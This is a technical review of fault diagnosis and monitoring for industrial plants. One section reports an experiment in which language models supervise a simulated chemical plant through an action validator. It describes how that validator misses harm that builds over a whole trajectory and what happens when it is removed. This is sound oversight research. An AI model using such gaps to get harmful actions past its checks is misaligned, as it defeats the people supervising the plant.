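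It is unclear whether the controller has made an error, because it also receives the flow measurements. In a tank with a base of 10 square metres, a half-metre drift in the level reading leaves 5 cubic metres of liquid unaccounted for. The Handbook lists correct feedback that a controller ignores or misinterprets as a separate cause. But the discrepancy could equally come from a leak, in which case the true level would be no higher than the reading. A cautious controller would stop filling until someone had checked, which would lose some production. Whether continuing to fill is an error depends on whether there is a written requirement for the controller to compare its instruments.

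An experiment can test this distinction by introducing the two kinds of error separately. *POIROT* (2026) does this with several language-model agents that plan a patient's rehabilitation. In one case, an agent chooses the right exercise plan but sets the intensity too high. In another, a measuring device reports a false deficit in the patient's sense of limb position, and the agents reason correctly from it. The false measurement conflicts with how well the patient can walk, so the error can be found from the available evidence. Any combination of seven components may be at fault, including none, which gives 128 possible answers. An industrial version would need the same design, with sensor faults and controller errors introduced both alone and together.

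### Language models supervising a simulated chemical plant

Alhazmi, of the petrochemical company SABIC, let general-purpose language models manage abnormal situations on the Tennessee Eastman plant. Ordinary feedback loops ran the plant, and a program called the model whenever an alarm sounded and every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour episode. The model received a summary of alarms, trends and distances to the safety limits, then chose one of 12 diagnoses and one action.

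The model could change a set point, switch on protective control functions that the basic system left off, run a prepared procedure such as a production cut, do nothing, or shut the plant down. It could not move a valve directly. A validator rejected any action outside fixed limits. If the action was to change a set point or switch on protective functions, the validator also ran a six-hour simulation to check whether it would make matters worse.

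Of the 13 scenarios, five needed no intervention, five tripped the reactor-pressure interlock under basic control, and three required a change of product grade that basic control could not deliver. Each scenario ran with three different sets of measurement noise (seeds), giving 39 episodes. An interlock trip or a shutdown counted as failure.

| Supervisor | Episodes within limits | Episodes with a correct diagnosis | Actions the validator rejected |
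|---|---|---|---|
| None (basic control) | 24 of 39 | – | – |
| Engineered reference controller | 39 of 39 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 of 39 | 33 of 39 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 of 39 | 32 of 39 | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 30 of 39 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 29 of 39 | 13 |

Sonnet 5 at high effort was the main model, and it diagnosed the cause in all 15 safety-critical episodes. Basic control failed only in those 15, but Alhazmi had chosen the scenarios so that basic control would fail in every one and the reference controller in none. Basic control's score of 24 out of 39 therefore reflects the mix of scenarios more than the quality of the control.

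A fixed table of alarm responses, given the same summary and actions, matched the main model at staying within limits, but it identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 safety-critical episodes. Keeping this plant safe mostly required switching on protective functions that engineers had already built, so staying within limits is not evidence of a correct diagnosis.

The diagnosis score is also generous. It counts an episode as correct if any of the model's diagnoses matches any of the scenario's one or two labels. Picking one of the 12 diagnoses at random each of the 12 times would succeed in 65% of episodes with one label and 89% of those with two. Alhazmi acknowledges that this is a best-of-n score and that accuracy was consistently lower for the final diagnosis alone. The final diagnosis matters more because a maintenance crew can act on only one answer.

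The way the summary presented information limited what the main model could diagnose. At first the summary listed the target for product grade beside the measured value, and the model took no action in three of the nine grade-change episodes, leaving the product 13.6 mol% away from its target. When the summary stated the difference as a number, the model corrected the grade in all nine.

### The three trips and the needless interventions

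The four model configurations ran 156 episodes, and three ended in a trip. In one, Sonnet 5 at low effort faced a change in reactant composition while production was high. It misdiagnosed the fault as a sticking valve, switched on the wrong protective functions and kept adjusting set points until the stripper overfilled after 11.6 hours. At high effort, the same model identified the composition change and kept the plant running under the same noise. A single pair of episodes cannot show how much reasoning effort helps in general.

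In another, GLM-5.2 faced a random disturbance in feed composition that would have corrected itself. Reactor pressure was normal and no variable was approaching a limit, but the model diagnosed a compound fault, meaning several faults at once. It switched on both sets of protective functions, cut production and moved several set points. These actions upset the vessel levels, and the stripper drained to its lower limit after 16.5 hours.

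GLM-5.2 also caused the last trip, in a grade-change episode that did need intervention. It first diagnosed the composition change correctly and took the right action, but later changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not happened. It then made set-point changes that overfilled the stripper.

In both episodes that GLM-5.2 failed, basic control kept the plant within its limits, so the model's own actions caused the trips. In the episode that Sonnet 5 failed, the plant also tripped under basic control, on reactor pressure. In all three episodes, every action that reached the plant had passed the validator, which checks each action separately over six hours in a simulation that omits the actual disturbance. A list of forbidden actions would not have flagged these episodes, but a rule about the whole trajectory could have.

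The models also intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no action. Only one of these interventions led to a trip, so Alhazmi concludes that unnecessary action is usually inconsequential. These interventions still matter for diagnosis, because each one changes the plant's state and adds another possible cause for a monitor to check.

Alhazmi then repeated the main model's 39 episodes without the simulation check, and again with no validator at all. The plant stayed within its limits every time. In the original runs, the simulation check had never rejected any of this model's actions, and the fixed limits had blocked three, all at or barely beyond those limits. Even if the episodes were independent, 39 without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. Alhazmi did not repeat the test with GLM-5.2, which had the most rejected actions and two of the three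 trips.

### Whether the experiment combined faults

One safety-critical scenario combined a change in reactant composition with a second disturbance, and one grade change took place during a disturbance. Both are combinations of process disturbances. Alhazmi introduced no sensor or actuator faults, so no scenario combined two equipment faults, or an equipment fault with unsafe behaviour by the supervisor. Where a scenario had two labels, a model had to name only one, so these scenarios did not test whether it could identify every fault present.

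The sensors were noisy but never faulty, so the experiment also did not test a supervisor misled by faulty readings. It covered only one simulated plant and did not compare the supervisor with human operators. Engineers had already prepared functions that could remedy every safety-critical scenario. Within these limits, the experiment is good evidence that a language model can keep a plant running through single disturbances.

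### Whether anyone can prove a controller safe

Thirty-nine episodes cover a tiny part of what a plant can do. Engineers can search for violations more systematically with a falsification tool, which repeatedly changes a simulation's inputs to try to break a rule. Yusuf and Gaaloul tried one on eight rules for three simulated systems. It found violations of seven rules under conventional controllers and five under learned ones, although a table in the same paper gives eight and six.

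Finding fewer violations could mean that the controllers are safer or that the search is less effective. For the steam condenser, one of the three systems, the search was at least partly responsible, because it sometimes missed violations that the learned controllers could produce. The tool found a violation in all 30 attempts with the conventional controller, taking 0.2 seconds on average. With four types of learned controller, it succeeded in 24 to 29 attempts out of 30 and took 74 seconds on average. A failed search is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a learned controller than for the conventional one.

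No algorithm can decide, for every neural-network controller and plant, whether the system will ever reach a bad state. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* for networks that repeatedly read the plant's state and issue a command.

The proof uses a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can raise, lower and test two counters. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it eventually stops. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that carries out one of the machine's instructions at each control step, and a plant that returns the command as its next state. The system reaches the bad state exactly when the machine stops. The network needs only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, so the problem remains even with a simple plant and a modest network.

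Despite this result, an engineer may still be able to prove that a particular controller is safe, for instance with a barrier certificate. For plants that certain automata can describe, including those that switch between linear equations, Schilling and Zimmermann show that checking one step, then two, then three will eventually find any bad state the system can reach. If there is none, the search never ends. For such a plant, a question about a fixed period, such as the next 24 hours, can always be answered by computation, though the computation may be enormous. The result's proof also relies on counters that can grow without limit, whereas a digital controller and a plant model with a fixed number of digits have finitely many states.

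The same construction shows that no algorithm can test diagnosability for every neural-network control system. This time the system has a second starting state, from which it stays idle forever, and the monitor logs only the passing of time. If the bad state is reachable, the violation leaves the same log as the idle run, so the monitor can never detect it. If the bad state is unreachable, the violation never occurs and counts as diagnosable by default. An algorithm that could test diagnosability for all such systems would therefore also decide reachability, which is impossible.

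## Testing diagnosability when the plant model is learned

The twin-plant test, which searches for a faulty run and a healthy run with the same log, needs a model of everything the plant can do. In the examples so far, an engineer wrote that model. For a large plant, or one with a neural network in the control loop, engineers may be unable to write the model and may instead infer it from logs, experiments or a simulator. The test also works on a learned model, but whether the verdict applies to the plant itself depends on which of the plant's runs the model contains.

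### Which verdicts carry over

Let L be the set of runs the plant can produce and M the set of runs the learned model can produce. Runs in both sets can include faults as events, but the monitor does not observe these events.

Suppose M contains every run in L, with the faults correctly labelled. If a fault is diagnosable within k events in M, it is also diagnosable within k events in the plant. To see why, consider a plant run in which more than k events have followed the fault, and any other plant run with the same log. Both runs are in M, and because the fault is diagnosable there, every run in M with that log includes the fault. The other plant run therefore includes it too. However, an ambiguous pair in M may be spurious, because the plant may be unable to produce one of the two runs.

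Now suppose M contains only runs in L, but may be missing some of them. Any ambiguous pair in M is then also ambiguous in the plant, because the plant can produce both runs and their logs match. But a fault that is diagnosable in M may not be diagnosable in the plant, because M may be missing a healthy run that has the same log as a faulty one.

| What the learned model contains | Verdict "diagnosable" | Ambiguous pair |
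|---|---|---|
| Every real run, perhaps with invented ones | holds for the plant | may be spurious |
| Only real runs, perhaps not all | may be wrong | holds for the plant |
| Some real runs and some invented ones | may be wrong | may be spurious |

The test result depends as much on correct labels as on the recorded runs. If a leak went unnoticed during recording, the model includes that run as healthy, and the test may pair it with a correctly labelled leak run that produced the same log.

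Engineers can check a suspicious pair of runs on the plant itself. The idea comes from black-box checking, which *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) describes as a loop. A program learns a model, searches it for a run that breaks a requirement, and tries that run on the real system. If the real system behaves differently, the program uses the difference to correct the model. To test diagnosability, an engineer would replay both runs of the pair, injecting the fault into one. If the logs differ, the pair is spurious. If they agree, the engineer can stop after Cassez's limit of 2n² steps, which is 200 steps for a plant with at most ten states.

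No such experiment can confirm that a fault is diagnosable, because diagnosability depends on every possible run, including those nobody has tried. *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai, 2026) studies a similar problem in control. Its method starts from a finite set of observed runs and a finite set of runs known to be impossible, such as a machine producing output before anyone switches it on. Many different plants fit such data, and the only runs they all share are the observed ones and their beginnings. The method therefore accepts a controller only if it works for every plant that fits the data.

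By that standard, a finite record can never prove that a fault is diagnosable. Suppose the longest run on the impossible list has 20 events. A healthy plant can run for 20 events without matching anything on the list. The data is then consistent with any later behaviour, including a fault after which the plant keeps producing the same log as a healthy one. Proving diagnosability therefore requires an assumption that covers infinitely many runs, such as a physical law, a limit on the number of states, or linear equations. The learning methods below differ mainly in which assumption they make.

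### Why combinations go missing

Runs with several faults are the most likely to be missing from a learned model. If two independent faults each occur in one run per 1,000, both occur together in one run per million. The chance that N runs include no such case is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when N is about 3 million. By comparison, about 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing one particular fault at least once. A tank that fills and drains once an hour would take more than 340 years to complete 3 million cycles.

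Ten such faults form 45 pairs, and seeing every pair at least once takes about 6.8 million runs. Even that many runs are not enough to learn how the pairs behave, because the log can depend on the order of the faults, their sizes and the time between them. For example, in the toy plant whose two faults together restore the healthy log, the time between the faults determines whether the log ever changes, so a single run would show only one of the two outcomes. Faults with a common cause occur together more often, so they need fewer runs, as long as the cause was present during recording.

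A model that reproduces just the recorded runs will therefore usually contain only healthy runs and runs with a single fault, so a result of "diagnosable" does not carry over to the real plant. In the version of the toy plant where fault 1 alone and both faults together produce aaa…, such a model has no run with both faults, so fault 2 passes the test even though it is not diagnosable. The engineer has unintentionally made the single-fault assumption. Measuring the model's accuracy on fresh data is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because it affects only one run in a million.

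### Simulation and deliberate fault injection

Engineers can cause rare faults deliberately instead of waiting for them. They can add an offset to a sensor reading or open a drain to imitate a leak, either in the plant or in a simulator. In a plant with 20 fault types, injecting every set of up to three faults 50 times would take 67,500 runs. Varying the size and timing of the faults multiplies the number of tests. With five sizes for each fault and ten different delays between the two faults, the 190 possible pairs become 47,500 different tests.

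*Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* (2023) calls exhaustive fault injection impractical and proposes using formal models to reduce the number of faults to inject. It also proposes analysing faults while learning the model, so that the model includes the faulty system's behaviour. In practice, fault injection campaigns may omit combinations of faults. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), researchers trained a probabilistic model of a driving system on normal runs and runs with random faults. They repeated each fault 20 to 50 times but injected only one at a time. The resulting data can help find dangerous single faults but contains no examples of one fault masking another.

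Some fault combinations are too dangerous to inject on a real plant. A simulator removes the danger, but its runs with combined faults are only as accurate as its physics. For example, if a simulator of the tank keeps the leak rate constant as the level falls, an upward sensor drift can cancel the leak exactly until the tank is empty. This creates an ambiguous pair that the real plant doesn't have. A simulator whose sensors can stick but never drift makes the opposite error, because it leaves out this combination.

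Simulators also contain mistakes. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) tests a method for finding them in simulators used to train controllers. Its examples include a missing Coriolis term (a force that arises in rotating systems), a cruder method of numerical integration and two swapped observations. The method separates wrong parameter values from errors that no parameter value can explain, and in one set of tests it recognised all seven errors of the second kind. These errors are a particular problem if the same simulator trained the controller and supplied the faulty runs for the monitor, because the controller and the monitor would then have learned from the same wrong physics.

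Fault injection also changes how often faults occur. It can show what a leak combined with a drifting sensor looks like, which is what a diagnosability test needs, but not how likely the combination is. A monitor that ranks explanations by probability therefore needs fault rates from another source.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

A learning program can choose its own experiments instead of relying on whatever happened during recording. The standard method is L*, which Angluin (1987) introduced in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*. It learns a regular language, meaning a set of event sequences that some finite automaton accepts, by asking two kinds of question:

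- A membership query asks whether one particular sequence is in the language.
- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it is not, the answer includes a counterexample, a sequence on which the automaton is wrong.

If every answer is right, L* learns the plant's language exactly. The model then contains all the plant's runs and no others, so either verdict on the model also holds for the plant. An engineer can often answer a membership query by trying the sequence on the plant. An equivalence query is much harder to answer because it concerns infinitely many sequences. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) notes that answering one perfectly is often impossible for a black-box system, so engineers use approximations.

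One approximation is to compare the proposed automaton with the plant on random sequences. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) gives Angluin's formula for the number of samples that should replace the i-th equivalence query:

qᵢ = (1/ε) (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up.

ε is the error rate the engineer will tolerate, and δ is the accepted probability of exceeding it. An automaton with an error rate above ε passes qᵢ independent samples with probability at most (1 − ε) to the power qᵢ, which is at most δ/2ⁱ. These probabilities sum to at most δ over all the queries. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the first query takes about 3,700 samples and the tenth about 9,900.

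This is a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, and *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) defines the error as the probability that a sequence drawn from the sampling distribution exposes a difference. If the samples come from ordinary operation, an automaton can omit every run with two faults and still have an error a thousand times smaller than ε = 0.001 allows. Lowering ε to one in a million means the first query needs about 3.7 million samples. Even then, the guarantee only limits how often the automaton is wrong, while diagnosability can depend on a single rare run. Drawing half the samples from runs with two injected faults would expose the omission much sooner, but the error rate would then describe the test programme rather than ordinary operation.

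Conformance testing uses a systematic list of test sequences instead of random ones. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes the W-method, under which a plant that passes every test is equivalent to the proposed automaton if the plant has no more states than the automaton. Without a limit on the plant's number of states, no finite list is enough, because some different machine will always pass every test, as *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) points out.

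A positive verdict therefore depends on the assumed limit on states, which has to allow for combinations of faults. Two faults together may put the plant in states that neither reaches alone. If an automaton learned from single faults is missing ten states, the tests need to allow for ten extra states. Each extra state multiplies the longest part of the W-method's list by roughly the number of possible inputs, so with five inputs the list becomes almost ten million times longer.

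### Learning the diagnoser directly

*A Learning-Based Approach for Diagnosis and Diagnosability of Unknown Discrete Event Systems* (Bates, Karimoddini and Karimadini, 2024) adapts this approach to fault diagnosis. Its algorithm learns a diagnoser without first learning a model of the plant. The diagnoser is an automaton that reads the log and reports what may have failed. Karimoddini's slides, *Event-based Fault Diagnosis under Different Levels of Uncertainty*, explain the algorithm with an example that has two logged events, a and b, and two hidden faults.

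A membership query now asks whether the plant can produce a certain log, and if so, which faults have occurred. The label is N if no run with that log contains a fault, Fᵢ if every such run contains fault i, and Aᵢ if some do and some do not. These are some of the answers in the example:

| Log | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| b | A₁ | fault 1 may have occurred |
| b, b, a | N | neither fault has occurred |
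| b, b, b | A₁A₂ | either fault may have occurred |
| b, b, b, b | F₁ | fault 1 has occurred |
| b, b, b, a, a | F₂ | fault 2 has occurred |

The algorithm stores the answers to its queries in a table whose rows are logs and whose columns are possible continuations. Logs with identical rows become one state of the diagnoser. The table is ready when every one-event extension of a row matches an existing row, and matching rows still match after the same event is added to both logs. In the example, the first proposed diagnoser has two states and allows only event b. The oracle, which answers the queries, returns the counterexample "b, b, a". Later the algorithm finds that "b" and "b, b" have the same label, although event a can follow "b, b" but not "b", so it adds a column for a to separate them.

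Faults are permanent, so once a log has the label F₁, the algorithm can give that label to every possible extension without another query. Similarly, every extension of an impossible log is also impossible. Karimoddini states that the algorithm always finishes and produces the smallest diagnoser that fits the query answers, assuming that faults are abrupt and do not stop the plant.

The equivalence query, as the slides define it, compares the possible logs but not their labels. Suppose a plant logs a repeatedly and always fails between the second and third a. The algorithm starts with the empty log and "a", both labelled N, so it proposes a diagnoser with a single healthy state that repeats a forever. This diagnoser allows the same logs as the plant but never reports the fault. The oracle therefore has to check the labels too.

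Providing the labels is a bigger problem. An experiment can prove the label A₁ by producing the same log once with fault 1 and once without it, but no experiment can prove F₁, which means that every run that produces the log contains fault 1, whatever other faults occur. An oracle that always answers correctly must already have the information that the diagnosability test was supposed to establish. The format allows the label F₁F₂ for two certain faults, but no log in the example's tables has it.

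### Models from recorded operation

Engineers often cannot try arbitrary sequences on a working plant and may have only a record of its past operation. Learning a model from such a record is called passive learning. The simplest model is a tree of the recorded runs, which contains only what the plant has done. If a faulty run and a healthy run in the tree have the same log for more than k events after the fault, engineers can use them to prove that a delay of k events is too short. But every recorded run ends, so the tree cannot contain a faulty run and a healthy run whose logs match forever.

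A learning program predicts behaviour beyond the record by merging states of the tree that look alike, which can introduce runs that the plant cannot produce. Suppose the log of the tank that fills and drains includes timeouts, and engineers record one healthy run and one run with an injected leak. The healthy log alternates between "high" and "low". After the leak, every "low" is followed by a timeout. If the program merges all states with the same last logged event, its model allows either "high" or "timeout" to follow "low", whether or not the tank leaks. The model therefore contains a leaking run that never times out, and the twin-plant test reports an ambiguous pair that does not exist in the tank.

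Keeping healthy and leaking states separate fixes this example by removing the impossible run in the merged model. A timeout now follows every "low" in a leaking tank, so the leak is diagnosable. But if the recorded leak was large, this result may be wrong for a smaller one, because a tank with a smaller leak sometimes fills before the timer expires, and the model omits that run.

*Fault diagnosis of discrete event systems with unknown models* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) starts with event logs labelled normal or faulty and extracts features of the faults from them. These two labels are enough for detection, but isolating simultaneous faults requires a record of which faults each run contained. Many plants have no reliable labels, only long records of apparently normal operation. A model of those records can still be used to trigger an alarm for any sequence it does not contain. For the tank, the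 first timeout would trigger the alarm. A new but harmless operating procedure would also trigger it, and the model does not identify which fault, or how many, caused the change. The model also contains no fault events, so a diagnosability test has nothing to compare.

### Repairing an incomplete model

A monitor can correct a mostly correct model during operation. Yeung and Kwong (2005), in *Fault Diagnosis in Discrete-Event Systems*, propose a learning diagnoser for models that include every state but lack some transitions. When the plant produces an output inconsistent with the model, the diagnoser works out which missing transitions could explain it.

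The example model has 16 states, three of them faulty, and is missing two transitions. After a few outputs, the plant must be in one of states 5 to 8. The next output can occur only in state 13, which is healthy, or state 15, which is faulty. Any one of eight possible missing transitions could explain this output, so the diagnoser cannot determine whether the fault has occurred. The following output can occur only in a healthy state. Because faults are permanent, the plant cannot have been in state 15, which leaves four possible transitions, all leading to state 13.

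Two more unexpected outputs give two more sets of possible transitions. The diagnoser then looks for combinations that include at least one transition from each set, as consistency-based diagnosis looks for components that cover every conflict. Eight combinations remain, each with two transitions, both necessary. The true combination is among them, but the outputs are not enough to identify it.

The method uses only the plant's outputs, because Yeung and Kwong believe test inputs are often infeasible in control systems. It needs an upper limit on the number of missing transitions, and the computation grows rapidly with that limit. The later paper *Fault Diagnosis in Discrete-Event Systems with Incomplete Models* (Kwong and Yonge-Mallo, 2015) gives conditions under which the diagnoser can learn the missing transitions, and conditions for weaker and stronger forms of diagnosability.

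Before the repair, every run in the model is real, but some real runs may be missing, so a verdict of "diagnosable" may be wrong. The repair can also hide a fault. Because the list of states is fixed, an unexpected output from an unlisted combination of faults may look like a missing transition between healthy states. The diagnoser would then add the symptom to its model of normal behaviour. Yeung and Kwong work out only the case of one failure mode, and their definition gives each state a single condition, either healthy or one failure mode. To cover two simultaneous faults, an engineer would have to define the combination as another mode and supply its states in advance.

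### Interval Markov models

A monitor can estimate the probability that the plant will soon break a safety requirement, instead of deciding whether a fault is certain. It can do this with a hidden Markov model, which consists of states the monitor cannot see, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probability of each observation in each state. Probabilities learned from a few examples can be badly wrong, so in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn an interval for each transition probability.

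They assume that the engineer already knows the states and the possible transitions. Each transition begins with a wide interval, such as 0.01 to 0.99. If the training runs leave a state N times and follow a particular transition k of those times, both ends of its interval move according to

new bound = (n × old bound + k) / (n + N).

The weight n represents how much evidence supports the old interval, and it increases by N after each batch of data. When the new frequencies fall outside the old intervals, the method uses a smaller weight so the conflicting data has more effect. With n = 10, a transition taken in 20 of 100 departures gets the interval 0.18 to 0.27. One taken in one of two departures keeps a much wider interval, 0.09 to 0.91.

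During operation, the monitor calculates the highest risk that any probabilities within these intervals would give for the current log. Skurka and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, this estimate is never lower than the risk calculated from the true probabilities. They also prove that the calculation takes polynomial time and that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the data grows without limit, provided that the model has the right states.

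These results do not guarantee a cautious monitor after a finite amount of training, because the true probabilities may fall outside the intervals. More data brings an interval closer to the true probability but also makes it too narrow for the remaining error, because its width shrinks roughly as 1/N while the sampling error shrinks only as 1/√N. Suppose a true probability is 0.3, n starts at 10 and all the data arrives in one batch. The interval contains 0.3 about two times in three after 100 departures, but only about one time in four after 1,000.

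In the experiments, the monitor was still cautious in most cases. The benchmarks included an aircraft approaching a runway with vehicles on it, two robots that had to avoid each other, and a game of snakes and ladders. On all but the largest models, the interval monitor missed fewer dangerous cases than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, except in a simplified version of snakes and ladders where the researchers had hidden some variables from the learning program. In one of the robot benchmarks, a monitor that used single probabilities instead of intervals underestimated the risk for almost half of the logs, though usually only slightly.

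Another benchmark had dangerous states that the training runs seldom reached. The monitor with single probabilities sometimes assigned these states a low risk, while the interval monitor overestimated their risk. This overestimate is useful for combinations of faults. If the model includes a state for "leak and drifting sensor" but has few examples of it, the intervals stay wide and the estimated risk stays high. If the engineer left that state out, the model has no interval for it and the guarantees no longer apply.

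To save data, the learning program looks for logs whose highest and lowest possible risks are far apart, then draws more runs from the hidden states that could have produced them. For one robot model with 2,161 states, this cut the learning time from about 220 to 110 seconds. The method requires a simulator that can start in any chosen state, because a real plant cannot be put into a rare combination of faults on demand. Each risk estimate took 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for single probabilities, which is fast enough for many plants.

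The method did not work well on the largest models. With 10,760 states, every learned monitor's estimates were far from ideal, and with 21,520 states, the method did not finish within 12 hours. Skurka and colleagues suspect this is partly because dangerous runs are much rarer in these models. Adding fault sets to a plant model would cause the same problems of size and rarity, since ten possible faults multiply the number of states by up to 1,024 and most of the new states are very rare.

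Interval models can also support a diagnosability test, because the test depends only on which transitions are possible. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call an interval model stable if every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero. All the probabilities that fit a stable model allow the same runs, so one test is enough. If some intervals include zero, an engineer can test twice, provided that the intervals are correct:

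1. Keep every transition whose upper bound is above zero. This model contains every real run, so if the fault is diagnosable, the verdict carries over to the plant.
2. Keep only the transitions whose lower bound is above zero. This model contains only real runs, so any ambiguous pair is real.

Suppose engineers watch a leaking tank fill 100 times, and the timer expires before the tank is full every time. The 95% upper limit on the probability of the tank filling before the timer expires is then about 3%, and the lower limit is zero. The leak is diagnosable only if the model excludes this transition, but the data is consistent with including or excluding it. More fillings would reduce the upper limit but never bring it to zero, so the engineers need a physical argument, such as a minimum leak size, to show that the tank cannot fill in time.

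### Linear plants, where recorded data can be enough

In a linear plant, data from healthy operation can be enough to design a monitor for simultaneous faults. Fattore and Valcher (2024), in *A data-driven approach to UIO-based fault diagnosis*, consider a plant with the equations

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + E d(k) + B f(k)

y(k) = C x(k).

Here x contains n state variables, such as levels and temperatures, and y contains the sensor readings. The vector u contains the m actuator commands, d contains r unmeasured disturbances, and f contains a possible fault for each actuator. An unknown-input observer estimates x from the commands and readings without being affected by d. In Fattore and Valcher's version, the estimation error falls to exactly zero after a fixed number of steps if there is no fault. A later fault makes the residual non-zero.

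With a known model, such an observer can identify any combination of actuator faults one step later if and only if two conditions hold. One is

rank [CB CE] = m + r.

This means that each actuator and disturbance affects the sensors in a way that no combination of the others can reproduce. This condition requires at least m + r sensors. The other condition ensures that the sensors provide enough information to recover the state despite the disturbances.

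Fattore and Valcher show how to check both conditions without knowing A, B, C or E. Engineers record the commands, states and readings during a fault-free experiment. They put the states at every step except the last into a matrix X_p, the states one step later into X_f, and the corresponding readings into Y_p and Y_f. The matrix U_p contains the commands. If the experiment was varied enough, the model-based conditions hold if and only if

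rank [X_p; Y_f] = n + r + m, and

rank [zX_p − X_f; Y_p; U_p] = n + r + m for every non-zero complex number z,

where semicolons mean that one matrix is stacked on another. The data-based design therefore succeeds exactly when the model-based design would. It does not even require enough data to identify all the plant's equations.

Fault recordings are unnecessary because a faulty actuator has the same effect as an extra command. If a valve lets in too little liquid, the plant responds as it would to a healthy valve with a smaller command, and the healthy data shows how the plant responds to commands. In a linear plant, the effects of several such errors add up, so the effect of a combination can be calculated even if it was never recorded. An automaton learned from logs has no comparable rule for combinations missing from the logs.

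For the experiment to be varied enough, the matrix of recorded commands, disturbances and states must have full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Disarò and Valcher (2023) proved a similar equivalence for observers without faults in *On the equivalence of model-based and data-driven approaches to the design*. They point out that engineers cannot check the rank condition directly, because the disturbances are unmeasured. Engineers can instead vary the commands enough that the condition should hold. Records of normal operation may not meet it. If a fixed linear controller calculates every command from the current state, the commands are weighted sums of the states, however long the recording lasts. Adding a test signal removes this dependence.

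The experiment must also measure the complete state, at least temporarily. Disarò and Valcher explain that this is unavoidable because infinitely many state models fit the same commands and readings. When measurements are noisy, the monitor also needs a threshold, so its answers are no longer certain.

Suppose the small tank's inlet valve may be faulty, a leak counts as an unmeasured disturbance, and the level sensor is the only instrument. Then m + r is 2 but there is only one sensor, so the rank condition fails, and the data-based test fails with it. Adding a flow meter just after the valve helps, because the valve affects the flow there but the leak does not. A second level sensor would not help, since the valve and the leak both act on the same level. This result does not cover sensor drift, because the equations allow faults only in the actuators, so the leak and the drifting sensor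 that cancel each other still need a different test.

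## How well combinations of faults can be told apart in noisy data

The rank conditions for linear plants, like the twin-plant test, show whether combinations of faults can be told apart. When the data are noisy, how difficult it is to tell them apart also matters. Two fault sets may produce different average readings, yet differ so little that a monitor needs many hours of data to distinguish them, which may be too long to wait.

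### Separation per reading

Suppose a residual in a healthy plant follows a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, and a fault shifts its mean by μ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is the average of ln(p/q) over readings from the faulty plant, where p is the probability density of a reading with the fault and q its density without. For a shift in the mean it is

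D = μ² / (2σ²).

A reading that is ten times as probable with the fault as without it adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the log-likelihood ratio. The contributions of independent readings add up, so n readings contribute nD on average, where D is the average contribution of one reading.

For the tank with a base of 2 square metres and one level sensor, the residual is r = q_leak − A · db/dt. Suppose the monitor calculates r once a minute, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.02 cubic metres a minute. A leak of 0.02 cubic metres a minute shifts the residual by one standard deviation, so D is 0.5. If the sensor also drifts upward by 0.009 metres a minute, the shift is 0.02 − 2 × 0.009 = 0.002, a tenth of a standard deviation, and D falls to 0.005.

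To keep both false alarms and misses at 5%, the monitor needs about 11 readings to detect the leak alone and about 1,080 to detect it alongside the drift, so the drift makes the leak about 100 times as slow to detect. Collecting 1,080 readings takes 18 hours, but if the metered flows are equal, the leak would empty a tank filled to 2 metres in 200 minutes. Calculating the residual more often would help only if the noise in successive readings stayed independent.

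Isolation can be even harder. *Quantitative Fault Diagnosability Performance of Linear Dynamic Descriptor Models* (Eriksson, Krysander and Frisk) defines the distinguishability of one fault from another as the smallest divergence between the first fault, at a given size, and the second at any size. In the tank, the leak and the drift together produce the same residual as a leak of 0.002 alone, so the distinguishability is zero and taking more readings will not help.

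A second, healthy level sensor solves only part of this problem. Its residual soon shows that something is wrong, but a downward drift in that sensor alone would explain this residual equally well, as in the tank without noise. Only the small shift in the first residual counts against that explanation, so the monitor still needs about 1,080 readings to distinguish such a drift from the actual faults.

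Eriksson and colleagues calculate distinguishability for a model of an electric motor with two possible faults, a disturbance in the input voltage and an offset in the speed sensor. Each value in the table covers all the readings in the window.

| Fault | Readings | Separation from healthy | Separation from the other fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 2 | 0.037 | 0 |
| Voltage | 5 | 0.593 | 0.040 |
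| Speed sensor | 2 | 0.072 | 0.038 |
| Speed sensor | 5 | 0.915 | 0.579 |

With two readings, a monitor cannot isolate the voltage fault, because some pattern of sensor errors would produce the same readings. With five readings it can, but the voltage fault's separation from the sensor fault is still only a fifteenth of its separation from the healthy motor.

These values also limit what any residual can achieve. For a distinguishability of D, the best residual that is unaffected by the other fault shifts by √(2D) standard deviations, which is 0.28 for the voltage fault with five readings. When the limit is this low, an engineer needs a longer window or another sensor, because a better-designed residual cannot exceed it.

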